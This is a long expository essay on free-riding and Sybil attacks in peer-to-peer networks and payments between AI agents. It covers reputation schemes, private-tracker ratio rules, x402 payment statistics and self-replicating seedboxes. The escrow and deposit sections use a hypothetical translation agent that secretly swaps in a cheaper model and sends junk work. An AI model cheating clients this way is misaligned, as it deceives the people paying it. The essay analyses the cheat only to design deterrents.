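Under proportional share, an attacker gains nothing by connecting extra identities to the same neighbour, but can gain by connecting each one to a different neighbour.

Suppose X can upload at 100 KB/s, A at 110 and B at 10, and all three trade with one another under this rule. X and B end up sending everything to A, which returns 100 KB/s to X and 10 to B.

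X now splits into two identities with 50 KB/s each. X1 trades only with A, and X2 trades only with B. X2 sends B so much that B sends most of its bandwidth to X2 and little to A. A therefore sends less to B and more to X1, and the trade between A and B gradually stops. In the end, X1 gets all of A's 110 KB/s and X2 gets all of B's 10. X now downloads at 120 KB/s instead of 100 while uploading as much as before, and A's download falls from 110 KB/s to 50.

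Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium* that a peer can at most double its download with a Sybil attack, whatever the shape of the network. According to Wicht and colleagues, an earlier proof had set the limit at three times the original download. An earlier poster, *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange* (2022), explains that the result assumes the attacker divides its existing upload among its false identities, each identity trades only with the attacker's original neighbours, and the identities don't trade with one another.

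The 2024 abstract says BitTorrent uses proportional sharing, but the usual clients give equal shares to the peers that win their upload slots. The limit therefore applies only to ordinary trading by clients like PropShare. It doesn't cover free data for newcomers, which a peer can collect again under each new name.

### Why a neutral reputation score can't work

Fake identities can do more damage when peers rely on one another's reports. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation rule can withstand Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike. Traupman explains that their result covers any system where swapping the peers' names would leave the scores unchanged.

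Suppose a network has ten peers and Mallory has the lowest score. Mallory creates ten fake identities that report the same dealings with one another as the ten original peers. A scoring rule based only on the pattern of reports can't distinguish the copy from the original, so it must give the copy of the top-ranked peer the same score as the real one. Mallory now controls an identity with the highest score in the network.

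A reputation system can defend against Sybil attacks by treating some identities differently from others. EigenTrust starts its trust calculation from a few pre-trusted peers. Alternatively, each peer can start from itself and measure how much a stranger has helped it, either directly or through peers that have helped it.

### Measuring trust by maximum flow

Suppose Mallory has sent 4 units of data to peer A and 6 to peer B, and B has sent 20 to A. Trust in Mallory can reach A by two routes:

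```
Mallory --4--> A
Mallory --6--> B --20--> A
```

Each link can carry only as much trust as the amount of data sent over it. The direct route carries 4, and the route through B carries 6, the capacity of its smaller link. Mallory's maximum flow to A is therefore 10, and A uses this as Mallory's score.

Mallory now creates 1,000 fake peers, each claiming to have sent Mallory 1,000 units. Every route from a fake peer to A must pass over Mallory's links to A and B, which carry only 10 units, so no fake peer can score more than 10, however much data it claims to have sent.

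However, each fake peer can have a score of 10. If A judges them separately and gives each one 10 units of service, the 1,000 fakes get 10,000 units in total. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) describes the same attack with three fakes. To limit the fakes to 10 units in total, A has to deduct the service it provides from the capacity of the links. If it gives the first fake 4 units over the direct link, only the 6 units through B remain for the other 999.

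Seuken and Parkes prove that this weakness affects every scoring rule with what they call strong transitive trust, under which a peer that trusts Mallory enough will also serve everyone Mallory vouches for. They find a rule with a weaker form of transitive trust that prevents the worst attacks. But any rule that lets trust pass from one peer to another still leaves attackers some smaller gain.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a mistake in an earlier proof by Seuken and Parkes, which left out the real work an attacker must first do for an honest peer. They showed that attackers can still gain without limit if adding another fake identity never lowers the scores of the existing fakes. Maximum flow meets this condition when peers don't use up the links.

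### BarterCast and the price of sharing trust

Tribler, a BitTorrent client, used maximum flow in a system called BarterCast. Peers exchanged reports of their transfers, and each peer calculated the flow between itself and the peers that wanted its data. According to Stannat and colleagues, BarterCast punished free riders effectively but was vulnerable to the attack in which many fake identities draw on the same real contribution.

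They add that a later design, Netflow, reduced the problem by also limiting how much trust could pass through each peer. But Netflow was poor at telling cooperative peers from free riders.

Honest peers also lose credit under a shared limit. Suppose B has sent A 10 units, and ten honest newcomers have each sent B 10 units. If A lets B pass on only 10 units of trust in total, the newcomers get an average of one unit each for the 10 they sent. A can't tell these ten real peers from Mallory's thousand fake ones, so it has to treat both groups the same way.

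### One-hop reputations

In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues proposed letting trust pass through only one intermediary. They had monitored 55,523 swarms in August 2007 and found that more than 91.5% of the pairs that met in one swarm never met in another, even assuming that nobody ever left a swarm. If peers stayed for eight hours, fewer than 1% of pairs met again. A peer that kept uploading after finishing its own download could therefore expect almost nothing back from those it had helped.

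But a few peers took part in many swarms. The study found that 97% of peers had a link either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular peers, which could vouch for others.

Suppose A and B have never met, but both have dealt with a popular peer, I. When B asks A for data, the following happens:

1. A and B exchange lists of up to 2,000 popular peers and find that I is on both.
2. B shows A a dated receipt, signed by I, that gives B's record with I.
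3. A calculates B's score from its own record with I and B's.
4. If the score is high enough, A can serve B. I then records the transfer, so that A can later use the credit with other peers that know I.

The score is the product of two ratios:

```
A's weight for I = (received from I or through I) / (sent to I or through I)
I's record of B  = (sent by B) / (received by B)
B's score        = A's weight for I × I's record of B
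```

If A has received 30 megabytes from I and sent 20 to I, A's weight for I is 1.5. If B has sent 40 megabytes to I and received 50 from I, I's record of B is 0.8. B's score is the product of the two, 1.2, which is above the prototype's threshold of 0.9, so A can serve B. When A and B know several of the same popular peers, A averages the scores from up to ten of them.

An attacker can let a fake identity use credit earned from an intermediary, but can't increase that credit by claiming huge transfers between fake identities, because the intermediary never lets a balance fall below zero. Another peer can also ask the intermediary to reserve the credit before a transfer, which stops two fake identities from using the same credit at once.

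The design weakens this limit by counting each megabyte sent directly to a popular peer as 100. Piatek and colleagues chose this weighting because popular peers wanted only 1.6% of all the data in the trace, so uploads to them couldn't create enough credit for everyone else's trades. It also gave popular peers a reason to act as intermediaries, since others would compete to serve them. But Mallory could earn 100 megabytes of credit by uploading one to a popular peer. A dishonest popular peer could also sign receipts for uploads that never happened, though it would first have to contribute widely to become popular.

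Honest newcomers can start using the system fairly quickly, at least if everyone else already uses it. In calculations based on the trace, a newcomer could identify the most useful intermediaries after meeting a few dozen peers. It then had to upload to one of them, or to someone who already had credit with one.

Getting something back took longer. A peer met eight of its ten intermediaries again within a few hundred encounters, whereas direct reciprocity would take tens of thousands. But most peers in the trace met only hundreds of others during the month, so an occasional user might still wait weeks to benefit.

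In a test with 100 PlanetLab computers, one-hop reputations reduced the median download time for a 25-megabyte file from 972 to 766 seconds. The peers had exchanged another file beforehand to build their records. Piatek and colleagues attribute the improvement to peers remembering which others were fast, so the test doesn't show how well the system resists fake identities.

Peers in this design use a distributed index to find an intermediary's current internet address. An attacker could put a false address in the index, but the machine at that address couldn't sign receipts with the intermediary's key. The attack could therefore stop A from reaching I but wouldn't let Mallory pose as I.

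### AgentValve's limit on trust between AI agents

*AgentValve* applies maximum flow to payments between AI agents and uses up the links as agents spend. Each link has a limit in money. Suppose the importer's agent trusts another importer's agent with up to $20, and that agent trusts a translator with up to $10. If the importer's agent pays the translator $5, a program on the blockchain sends the money and reserves $5 on both links. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

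- After positive feedback, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the importer's agent gains a direct link to the translator worth $5.
- After negative feedback, both links permanently lose $5. The other importer's agent therefore loses some of its standing for having trusted a bad translator.
- If the deadline passes without feedback, the reserved trust becomes available again, but no direct link forms.

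If the honest agents' links to an attacker's identities add up to $20, those agents can have at most $20 at risk with the attacker at any time. Creating more identities doesn't raise this limit, and neither do false payments or ratings among them.

A test of this limit used up to 10,000 fake identities, on an artificial network and on a graph of 1,055 participants based on Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk stayed the same as fakes were added, whereas it grew in proportion to their number under two rules that only added up positive feedback. Since the limit follows from the design, the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended.

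The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, so total losses can be much larger. If the importer's agent does not notice a bad translation before the feedback deadline, the reserved $5 of trust becomes available again, and the translator can cheat the agent on the next job. After ten such jobs the importer has lost $50. If the agent is fooled into leaving positive feedback, it trusts the translator with even more money.

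A malicious buyer can also attack honest sellers. It first buys services and leaves positive feedback, which creates links from its own identities to honest agents. It then routes payments through several honest agents and leaves negative feedback, which destroys trust between them. If each route has at most eight links, every dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most $7 of this trust. In tests on the Ethereum graph with this limit, each dollar destroyed $3.60 on average.

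The larger problem at present is that *AgentValve* would block many honest payments. The researchers tried 100 payments between random pairs in the Ethereum graph. Existing links couldn't support 44 of them by any route, and only 50 went through when each payment could use up to eight routes of ten links each. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, 99% went through with two routes.

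Repeat business would suffer less, because one satisfactory job creates a direct link. In the Ethereum data, 87% of payments were between a buyer and seller that had dealt with each other before. But open hiring matters most when an agent needs someone new, which is when the agent is least likely to find a route.

*AgentValve* also costs too much for very small jobs. Approving the simplest payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents in fees, up to about four times the average x402 payment. A cheaper blockchain such as Base could probably cut these fees a lot.

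New sellers can buy their first trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust they receive. A fraudster that pays $10 can take $10 from buyers before it needs more trust, so it only breaks even. An honest translator that pays $10 needs about 180 average jobs to earn it back. It could pay a few cents instead, but then it could take on only one small job at a time until it had satisfied some buyers.

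### Making each identity cost something

A network can also try to limit the number of identities directly. Seuken and Parkes point out that if creating an identity takes no money or effort, an attacker could create an unlimited number and take a little free service with each. The table compares four possible requirements, with illustrative figures for the deposit and the puzzle.

| Requirement for each identity | What 1,000 identities cost an attacker | What one costs an honest entrant |
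|---|---|---|
| Its own internet address | 1,000 addresses, rented or stolen | Usually nothing, but it can't join if someone else is using its address |
| A refundable deposit of $8 | $8,000 tied up, and the loss of any deposits the network seizes | $8 tied up |
| A puzzle that takes ten minutes | About a week on one ordinary computer | Ten minutes |
| Proof of a legal person behind it | The documents or cooperation of 1,000 people or companies | An identity check and some loss of privacy |

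Limits on the number of identities per IP address place no burden on most entrants, but they treat everyone behind a shared connection as one party. In Maze, this would have affected university users. It could also affect many honest AI agents that run in the same company's data centre. An attacker can avoid the limits by renting addresses from many providers.

Puzzles require as much work per identity from an honest entrant as from an attacker, and an attacker with faster hardware can solve them more quickly. Traupman mentions CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, as another way to stop automated registration. CAPTCHAs make little sense for a registry of AI agents, because the honest applicants are programs too.

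A deposit is better targeted, because an honest agent eventually gets its money back and a cheat may not. An $8 deposit would deter the translation agent in the earlier example if its client checked 5% of jobs. But $8 is about 145 average x402 payments, a lot for a new agent to tie up. Someone also has to decide when an agent has cheated, and a buyer might make a false complaint to avoid paying for good work.

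Linking each agent to a legal person makes it hardest to create identities in bulk, though a determined fraudster can use stolen documents or pay other people to register. This method requires the kind of trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary, and it would shut out owners who can't produce accepted documents.

Limiting each person to one agent would be impractical, since one owner may have good reasons to run dozens. A registry could let owners run as many agents as they liked but give all of an owner's agents one shared record. If one agent cheated, the others would lose standing too, and a thousand new agents would get no more starting credit than one. The importer could require this registration for translators of private contracts but let its agent buy five-cent jobs from anyone.

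## Share ratios, credits and payments

A registry that knows who owns each agent could also keep accounts of what each owner gives and receives. Private BitTorrent communities have done this for many years with share ratios. A member can earn credit by uploading to one person and use it to download from another. The accounts also give members a reason to keep seeding after a download finishes, which BitTorrent's own rule doesn't provide.

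### What private communities require

*Institutional solutions to free-riding in peer-to-peer networks* (Harris, 2018) examined three leading communities: What.cd for music, PassThePopcorn for films and BroadcasTheNet for television. Most people needed an invitation from an established member to join. If the newcomer cheated, the member who had invited them could lose the right to invite others, or even their own account. What.cd also admitted people who passed a timed interview about file formats and the site's rules. Each person could have only one account in a lifetime, so an expelled member couldn't easily return under a new name.

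What.cd's ratio rule applied once a member had downloaded 5 gigabytes. Someone who had downloaded 50 gigabytes had to have uploaded 25, or only 10 if they were still seeding everything they had downloaded. The site warned members who fell short, then put them on watch and finally banned them. (It still relied on self-reported upload totals.)

Members could also offer spare credit as bounties for missing files. The largest bounty on PassThePopcorn, for a 1978 short film, was enough credit to download more than 16,000 high-definition films.

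### Seeds and speeds in five communities

In *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues compared two public communities with three private ones. From September to December 2009, their software joined 444 swarms as new files appeared. Every 20 seconds, it contacted each peer it had found and recorded which pieces the peer had. The researchers used these records to measure how fast each peer downloaded and how long it stayed as a seed. The study covered 508,269 peers.

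| Community | Minimum contribution | Average seeds per leecher | Median download speed (KB/s) | Median seeding time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (public) | None | 2.6 | 42 | 1.8 |
| EZTV (public) | None | 6.6 | 37 | 4.7 |
| TVTorrents (private) | Enough credit for each download | 104.5 | 170 | 17.9 |
| TorrentLeech (private) | Overall ratio of 0.4 | 25.4 | 129 | 16.8 |
| PolishTracker (private) | Overall ratio of 0.55 | 63.8 | 166 | 20.2 |

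At these speeds, a 400-megabyte file would take more than two and a half hours to download on The Pirate Bay and about 40 minutes on PolishTracker.

The number of seeds per leecher exaggerates how much more private members contributed. In a steady swarm, it equals the average seeding time divided by the average download time. If members download for two hours and seed for 20, there are ten seeds per leecher. If a faster connection cuts the download to half an hour, there are 40, even though nobody seeds for longer. Seeding time is a better measure of effort, and the median seeding times of private members were still about 4 to 11 times the public medians.

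TVTorrents had so many seeds that they supplied nearly all the data once a swarm was about two hours old. Leechers had little need to trade with one another, so their choice of BitTyrant, PropShare or an ordinary client would hardly have mattered.

### The ratio rule or the choice of members

Meulpolder and colleagues attribute the long seeding times mainly to enforcement. The three private communities had quite different requirements but similar seeding times, which suggests to them that having a rule matters more than its details. But all three also admitted members by invitation only, and those members might have seeded generously without a rule.

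The selection of members probably explains part of the difference in speed between private and public communities. At least 7% of peers in the private communities downloaded at 1,250 KB/s or more, while almost nobody in the public ones did. A ratio rule may persuade some members to rent a faster server, but private communities could also choose people who already had good connections. According to Harris, some sites let members trade invitations with people who showed proof of a high ratio on another site and the results of an internet speed test.

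Harris used a framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. It distinguishes rules about who may join, what positions members can hold, what information they must provide and what they gain or lose by their actions. The private communities had all four kinds of rules, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one kind.

BroadcasTheNet is the most informative case because it had no ratio rule. Members had to seed each television episode for 24 hours or until they had uploaded as much as they had downloaded, and the site banned anyone who failed 15 times. It generally had more than 150 seeds per leecher, similar to the two sites with ratio rules. A community can evidently maintain a high level of seeding without an overall ratio rule, but BroadcasTheNet still made seeding compulsory, so its example doesn't show that selecting members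 carefully is enough.

Moderation gave members a reason to look for mistakes, because they earned credit by replacing mislabelled or poor files with better ones. Private communities were also better at keeping rare files available. Of 25 films released on videotape but never on DVD, PassThePopcorn had active copies of 24 and The Pirate Bay had 15, although The Pirate Bay had an estimated 50 million users and PassThePopcorn about 34,000.

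A cleaner test would follow the same members of one community before and after it introduced a ratio rule. Without such a test, the most likely explanation is that compulsory seeding worked because members couldn't easily replace a lost account, and that selection accounts for some of the extra speed.

### Why willing members can run out of credit

Members can upload only as much as other members download. Suppose a community requires a ratio of 0.5 and each of its five members has downloaded 10 gigabytes. Together they have downloaded 50 gigabytes, so they must also have uploaded 50. Member A has by far the fastest connection and supplies most of it:

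| Member | Uploaded (GB) | Ratio | Ratio if half of all downloads are free | Ratio with 50% extra credit for uploads | Ratio with 4 GB of credit for seeding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Under the plain rule (third column), C, D and E would lose their accounts. All three may have seeded day and night, but leechers got what they wanted from A and B first. Trying harder can't help all three unless somebody downloads more, because each extra gigabyte that E uploads is one that another member doesn't upload.

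Tribler's *BitTorrent or BitCrunch* (2009) introduced the term credit squeeze for a loss of performance caused by some peers lacking credit. Rahman's *Peer-to-Peer System Design* (2011) presents more detailed evidence, including a week of records from TVTorrents in February 2009, when there were about 25 seeding sessions for every downloading session. Members earned 1.5 credits for each byte they uploaded and paid one for each byte they downloaded, so the total credit grew by an average of 28 terabytes a day. The richest 10% of members gained 16 of those 28 terabytes, and almost all of them stayed in that group from day to day. This pattern is consistent with a squeeze, but the records don't show how many poorer members had to give up downloads they wanted.

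Simulations show that a credit squeeze can arise even among identical peers. Rahman gave 500 such peers the same starting credit and let them choose files at random. When that credit covered a tenth of a file, the peers transferred only 58% as much data as they would have with unlimited credit. When it covered ten files, they transferred 97% as much.

Rahman then made downloads ten times as fast for everyone and uploads ten times as fast for one peer in ten. Even with credit for ten files each, the peers reached only 77%, because the fast uploaders accumulated credit and 29% of peers had none left. Total data transferred also fell, although the network had more capacity. Giving uploaders 50% extra credit, as TVTorrents did, brought the 77% back up to 97%.

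The model leaves out trading between leechers, which would let slower members earn some credit while they download. This matters less on a site like TVTorrents, where seeds supplied nearly all the data.

### Free downloads and credit for seeding time

The last three columns of the five-member table show common remedies. Free downloads, which don't count against a member's ratio, would rescue C and D. Extra credit for uploads would rescue only C, and A would collect 15 of the 25 bonus gigabytes. Credit for seeding time would rescue all three, because it rewards members for being available even when nobody downloads from them.

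Each remedy also makes it easier to stay in the community while uploading little. In another of Rahman's simulations, 1,000 selfish peers seeded only when they lacked the credit for their next file. When 10% of them started with enough credit for a file, everyone ended up waiting to earn credit and downloads stopped. When 70% did, the network ran at about 97% of its maximum. At 90%, downloads stopped again because almost everyone had enough credit and nobody would seed. Jia, Rahman and colleagues conclude in *Systemic risk and user-level performance in private P2P communities* that both failures can happen under ratio rules as well as under credit systems.

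Free downloads can also change what members choose. On DIME, a community for live concert recordings, members turned to older files during a free period. Members can normally earn less upload credit from older files, because fewer people will want copies of them.

Credit for seeding time can reward people for seeding files that nobody is downloading. *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses data collected in May 2011 from CHDBits, a community with a minimum ratio of 0.7. The median member had spent 70 days downloading and 1,100 days seeding. These totals count each file separately, so seeding ten files for one day adds ten days. About 80% of the active swarms had no leechers, and members who seeded for longer hadn't necessarily uploaded more. *Measurements, analysis and modeling of private tracker sites* (2010), which covers 15 tracker sites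 over seven months, calls a similar problem "uploading starvation".

Idle seeds keep files available for the next person who wants them, but a rule that rewards every hour of seeding equally encourages members to seed popular files that already have 20 seeds, or to leave a client running with its upload speed set close to zero. BroadcasTheNet reduced the first problem by giving extra points for files with fewer than five seeds.

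### Mojo Nation and Dandelion

A few designers gave peer-to-peer networks their own currency. Mojo Nation, which ran from 2000 to 2002, paid users in tokens called mojo for supplying disk space and bandwidth, and users spent the tokens on services from others. Bram Cohen worked on it before he wrote BitTorrent.

Mojo Nation failed for several reasons. The company behind it ran short of money, and many people tried the software briefly and never came back, so the network lost their disk space. The currency also made the system complicated. Every small service needed a price and a payment, and a central server had to make sure that nobody spent the same token twice. BitTorrent avoids this by having leechers exchange pieces directly.

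Dandelion, a research design from 2007, kept the central server and gave it a larger role. Peer A encrypts each piece before sending it to peer B. B then asks the server for the key, and the server moves credit from B's account to A's before releasing the key. B therefore has to spend credit to read the piece, and A earns credit only if B asks for the key. B can also complain to the server if the piece is junk.

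Unlike signed receipts, this stops a receiver from taking a piece and disappearing. But the server has to take part in every exchange, so the exchanges stop if it fails. If 1,000 people download a file in 1,600 pieces, the server must handle 1.6 million requests for keys.

### How many x402 payments are real purchases

AI agents don't need a special currency for each network, because x402 lets them pay strangers in digital dollars. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base.

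Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. To find out who was paying whom, they grouped wallets that had the same source of money or shared an unlikely pattern in their addresses, then checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the payer's group.

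| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group from which no money left | 21% | $23.9 million |
| To another wallet in the same group, though some money left the group | 64% | $7.4 million |
| To a wallet outside any known group | 15% | $12.8 million |

Wallets with a common funder may still belong to different people, as with the reviewers in the ERC-8004 registry. Ling and colleagues reduced the risk of treating separate owners as one by not grouping wallets through exchanges, but wallets that a company manages for many customers could still appear to have a single owner. They therefore call only the first row fictitious.

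An operator can produce millions of payments for little money. In one case, a single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received about $416,000 and returned 98% of it to the funder. The operation used up less than $7,000 because the companies that submit x402 payments to the blockchain covered the fees.

Operators had a reason to do this because public lists rank services by number of payments. Maze users swapped the same file back and forth for much the same reason. The daily number of payments began its largest lasting fall when the largest of the submitting companies started charging for each payment on 1 January 2026.

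Only $187,861 of the money in the last row, or about $670 a day, went to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. The rest may have gone to genuine but unlisted services or to ordinary wallets. Ling and colleagues conclude that real purchases totalled between $187,861 and $20.3 million (the total of the last two rows). The average payment of five and a half cents, from Jin and colleagues' later count, probably includes many circular payments too, so it may not reflect what an agent pays for a typical job.

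Even a payment between strangers shows only that money changed hands. The blockchain doesn't record whether the seller delivered anything.

### Servers that pay their own rent

Payment could solve the seeding problem directly if a seed earned enough to cover its running costs. Some BitTorrent users already rent seedboxes, servers that seed files around the clock. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that lets a seedbox hold bitcoin, rent its own server and set up copies of itself. After a person has started the first one, each seedbox checks its finances every 12 hours and does the following:

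1. If it has less than two days of paid rent left, it sends its remaining bitcoin to the richest seedbox it knows of and waits for its lease to end.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it can afford a new server and still keep about 90 days' rent, it rents one, installs a copy of itself and gives the copy 40% of its remaining bitcoin.

The reserve in the third step varies slightly between generations. The seedboxes follow fixed rules and use no AI model, so they aren't AI agents in the usual sense, but an AI agent that had to support itself would face the same costs.

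Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the software with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the hosting company. In the first test, they gave the original seedbox €10,000 and no further income. It and its descendants grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one ran out of money on day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, €10,000 pays for about 3,060 server-days no matter how the seedboxes divide it, so this test mainly confirms that they followed their rules.

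In the second test, the researchers supplied income at about ten times the rent. Roughly half the payments got lost in the overloaded test network, but the seedboxes still received several times what they needed. Over 510 simulated days, 268 new servers started and 190 expired, with about 40 to 80 running for most of that time. The researchers suspended the income whenever 60 servers were running, because their computer couldn't run many more.

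No real users paid in either test. Storage cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the price of ordinary commercial storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that people might pay this for files that other services refuse to carry, but they leave the payment system to future work. That system would have to overcome the temptation to free-ride, since a BitTorrent user can download from a seed without paying and let others cover the rent.

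The seedboxes also depend on a central party for software updates. Each seedbox checks a public code repository every minute and installs whatever it finds there, without verifying who wrote it. Anyone who gained control of that repository could take over every seedbox and its money.

### Escrow, deposits and bad work

Payment compensates the seller, but one side still has to go first. Suppose a translation is worth $30 to the importer, its price is $20, and doing it properly costs the translator $8. A worthless translation costs nothing to produce. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is finished, changes who can cheat:

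| Arrangement | Most profitable way to cheat | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Importer pays first | Translator sends junk | $8 |
| Translator delivers first | Importer keeps the translation and doesn't pay | $20 |
| Escrow pays when the importer approves | Importer rejects a good translation and keeps it | $20 |
| Escrow pays on delivery | Translator sends junk | $8 |
| Escrow with an arbitrator who is always right, and the loser pays a $5 fee | None | Junk loses the translator $17, and a false complaint loses the importer $5 |

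Only the last arrangement gives both sides a financial reason to be honest, and it works because a competent arbitrator judges the translation while the escrow service only holds the money. An arbitrator who can't read Portuguese could judge the translation no better than the importer's agent, and nobody would hire an arbitrator for a five-cent job.

There is little information on how agents use escrow. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a page from a small analytics site, lists 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025, of which 156 were still open. It doesn't show how many of the others ended in a refund or a dispute. No one seems to have published counts of how often agents put down deposits or lose them.

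A deposit can deter cheating that escrow alone can't, because the seller can lose more than the price of one job. If clients check 5% of its jobs, the translation agent that secretly uses a cheaper model must stand to lose at least $8 when caught. If it charges $2 a job, withholding the payment isn't enough, but seizing a $6 deposit as well would bring the loss to $8.

For small jobs, the two sides can do without an arbitrator by splitting the work and payment into small parts. The importer's agent could pay 40 cents for each page of a 50-page contract and stop at the first bad one, so neither side would risk much more than the price of a page. BitTorrent peers limit their losses in the same way by trading a piece at a time, but the importer's agent would have to recognise a bad page when it arrived.

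## Why most peers did not cheat, and how AI agents behave

Paying page by page limits how much a cheater can take. Like most of the defences so far, it assumes that participants will cheat whenever they would benefit, but most BitTorrent users didn't. By early 2007, anyone could download BitTyrant, which usually finished downloads sooner than a standard client, or BitThief, which uploaded nothing. BitTyrant's website had more than 60,000 visitors on its first day. Yet ordinary swarms kept working, and most people in them still ran standard clients.

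Several of the explanations for this depend on people being busy, satisfied or generous, so they may not apply to AI agents.

### How many peers uploaded nothing

Ripeanu, Mowbray and colleagues (2006), in *Gifting technologies*, collected data from six BitTorrent communities. For three of them, they had figures for individual peers:

| Community | Uploaded nothing | Uploaded less than a quarter of what they downloaded |
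|---|---|---|
| etree | 6% | 28% |
| easytree | 5% | 24% |
| alluvion | 2% | 23% |

The two best-known Gnutella studies found that 66% and 85% of peers were free riders. Many of the BitTorrent peers that uploaded nothing probably weren't free riding on purpose. At etree, 81% of them were behind firewalls, which made them hard for other peers to reach, and half had been in the swarm for about three hours or less.

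These figures may miss some cheaters. The upload totals came from trackers, so a user who faked their total would look generous. A BitTyrant user wouldn't stand out either, because BitTyrant does upload.

Ganga (2010), in *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System*, separates "die-hard" free riders, who subvert the protocol with modified clients, from "lazy" ones, who follow the protocol but share as little as their settings allow. According to this Delft thesis, die-hard free riding is rare in practice and lazy free riding is common. Ganga took this from earlier work and didn't count users himself, but the table fits it fairly well. (Some of the peers in the last column may simply have had slow connections or just arrived.)

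Ganga then proved that BitTorrent gives some lazy free riders, but not all, a reason to share more, and that the same is true of BarterCast, Tribler's reputation system. In simulations, fewer had such a reason than the theory predicted. However, a user who changed the settings to share less could get either a slower or a faster download, and it was hard to predict which. Ganga suggests that this uncertainty may discourage free riding.

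### Default settings and the effort of changing them

Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well simply because most people used their client without modifying it. Of the peers the researchers measured, 88% used one of four clients (Azureus, BitComet, µTorrent and BitLord), so a few developers decided how most of those peers behaved.

Those developers made uploading the default. Most popular clients let users set a low upload limit but not a limit of zero, and most kept seeding after a download until the user closed the program. Ripeanu and colleagues argue that people give more when giving takes no effort and refusing takes some. They compare this to an American company's pension plan, where enrolling employees unless they opted out raised enrolment from 49% to 86%.

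Seeding could happen by accident. Many users of btefnet, a site for television episodes, had clients that downloaded new episodes automatically and then seeded them until somebody checked. Seeds made up 55% of peers at btefnet, compared with 28% at The Pirate Bay. The sites also differed in other ways, so automatic downloading may explain only part of the gap.

Ripeanu and colleagues also think users believed BitTorrent punished free riders even when it didn't. They found that free riders in swarms with many seeds could download faster than peers that shared, yet few people took advantage of this.

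Effort is a good explanation for why most peers didn't cheat before 2007, when free riding generally required modifying a client's source code. It is a weaker explanation afterwards, because BitTyrant was as easy to install as any other client and hundreds of thousands of people downloaded it. Piatek and colleagues described its release as a test of whether selfishness would harm real swarms, but it was a weak test because the released version always used its full upload capacity. Swarms that survived BitTyrant might still have failed if a popular client had withheld its surplus capacity.

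### Small gains for satisfied users

Cheating may also have saved too little time to be worth the trouble. At the median speed on The Pirate Bay in 2009, a 400-megabyte file took about 2 hours and 40 minutes to download. BitTyrant's median speedup in its first tests was 1.72 times, which would have cut more than an hour from that download. The same speedup would have saved about 17 minutes on PolishTracker, which had many seeds. Neither saving would have helped someone who left the file to download overnight.

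Liogkas and colleagues found that their selfish clients could sometimes get more bandwidth but slowed honest peers only slightly. Honest users therefore had little reason to retaliate or switch clients. This is evidence about what users stood to gain and doesn't show that they were satisfied with what they had.

### Selfish swarms may have died out

*How to Cheat BitTorrent and Why Nobody Does*, a 2005 technical report by David Hales and Simon Patarin of the University of Bologna, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on individual motives. As Piatek and colleagues summarise it, swarms with many generous peers survive while selfish swarms disappear. Suppose two swarms offer the same film. In one, several peers stay to seed, so downloads are quick and new users keep arriving. In the other, everyone leaves as soon as they finish, and eventually nobody has a complete copy. Users can leave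 the second swarm for the first without knowing who cheated.

If this is right, releasing a selfish client might do little lasting damage, because users would leave the swarms it ruined for other swarms. In a related article, *Computational sociology for systems "in the wild"*, Hales and Patarin (2005) argue that cooperation in an open system often emerges in ways that are hard to trace to individual behaviour.

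The idea is plausible but hard to test with the available data. Ripeanu and colleagues included only swarms with at least one seed and at least three peers that had transferred data. If selfish swarms die, a sample like this will contain few of them, and the survivors will look cooperative. A proper test would follow swarms from their first day and check whether those with more free riders died sooner.

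### Giving for its own sake

On sites without ratio rules, a user who stayed to seed got nothing in return. Seeds still made up between 28% and 55% of peers at the five such sites that Ripeanu and colleagues studied. Two of these sites, etree and alluvion, carried only legal content and had no special way to encourage seeding. Seeds made up 52% and 42% of their peers, compared with 28% and 31% at The Pirate Bay and torrentportal, where sharing was legally riskier.

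Local custom seems to have mattered too. The moderators of easytree, a site for concert recordings, credited its high level of sharing to the habits of people who had traded such recordings offline. Sharing fell when a large group without those habits joined, and the moderators introduced a minimum ratio to reverse the decline.

A small minority of peers uploaded most of the data. In half of the etree swarms the researchers examined closely, the top 10% of uploaders supplied more than 79% of the data. Piatek and colleagues likewise attribute most of BitTorrent's performance to a few very fast peers. So BitTorrent could work without most people being generous, as long as they ran a normal client and a few fast peers gave far more than they had to.

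### Agents that can change their own rules

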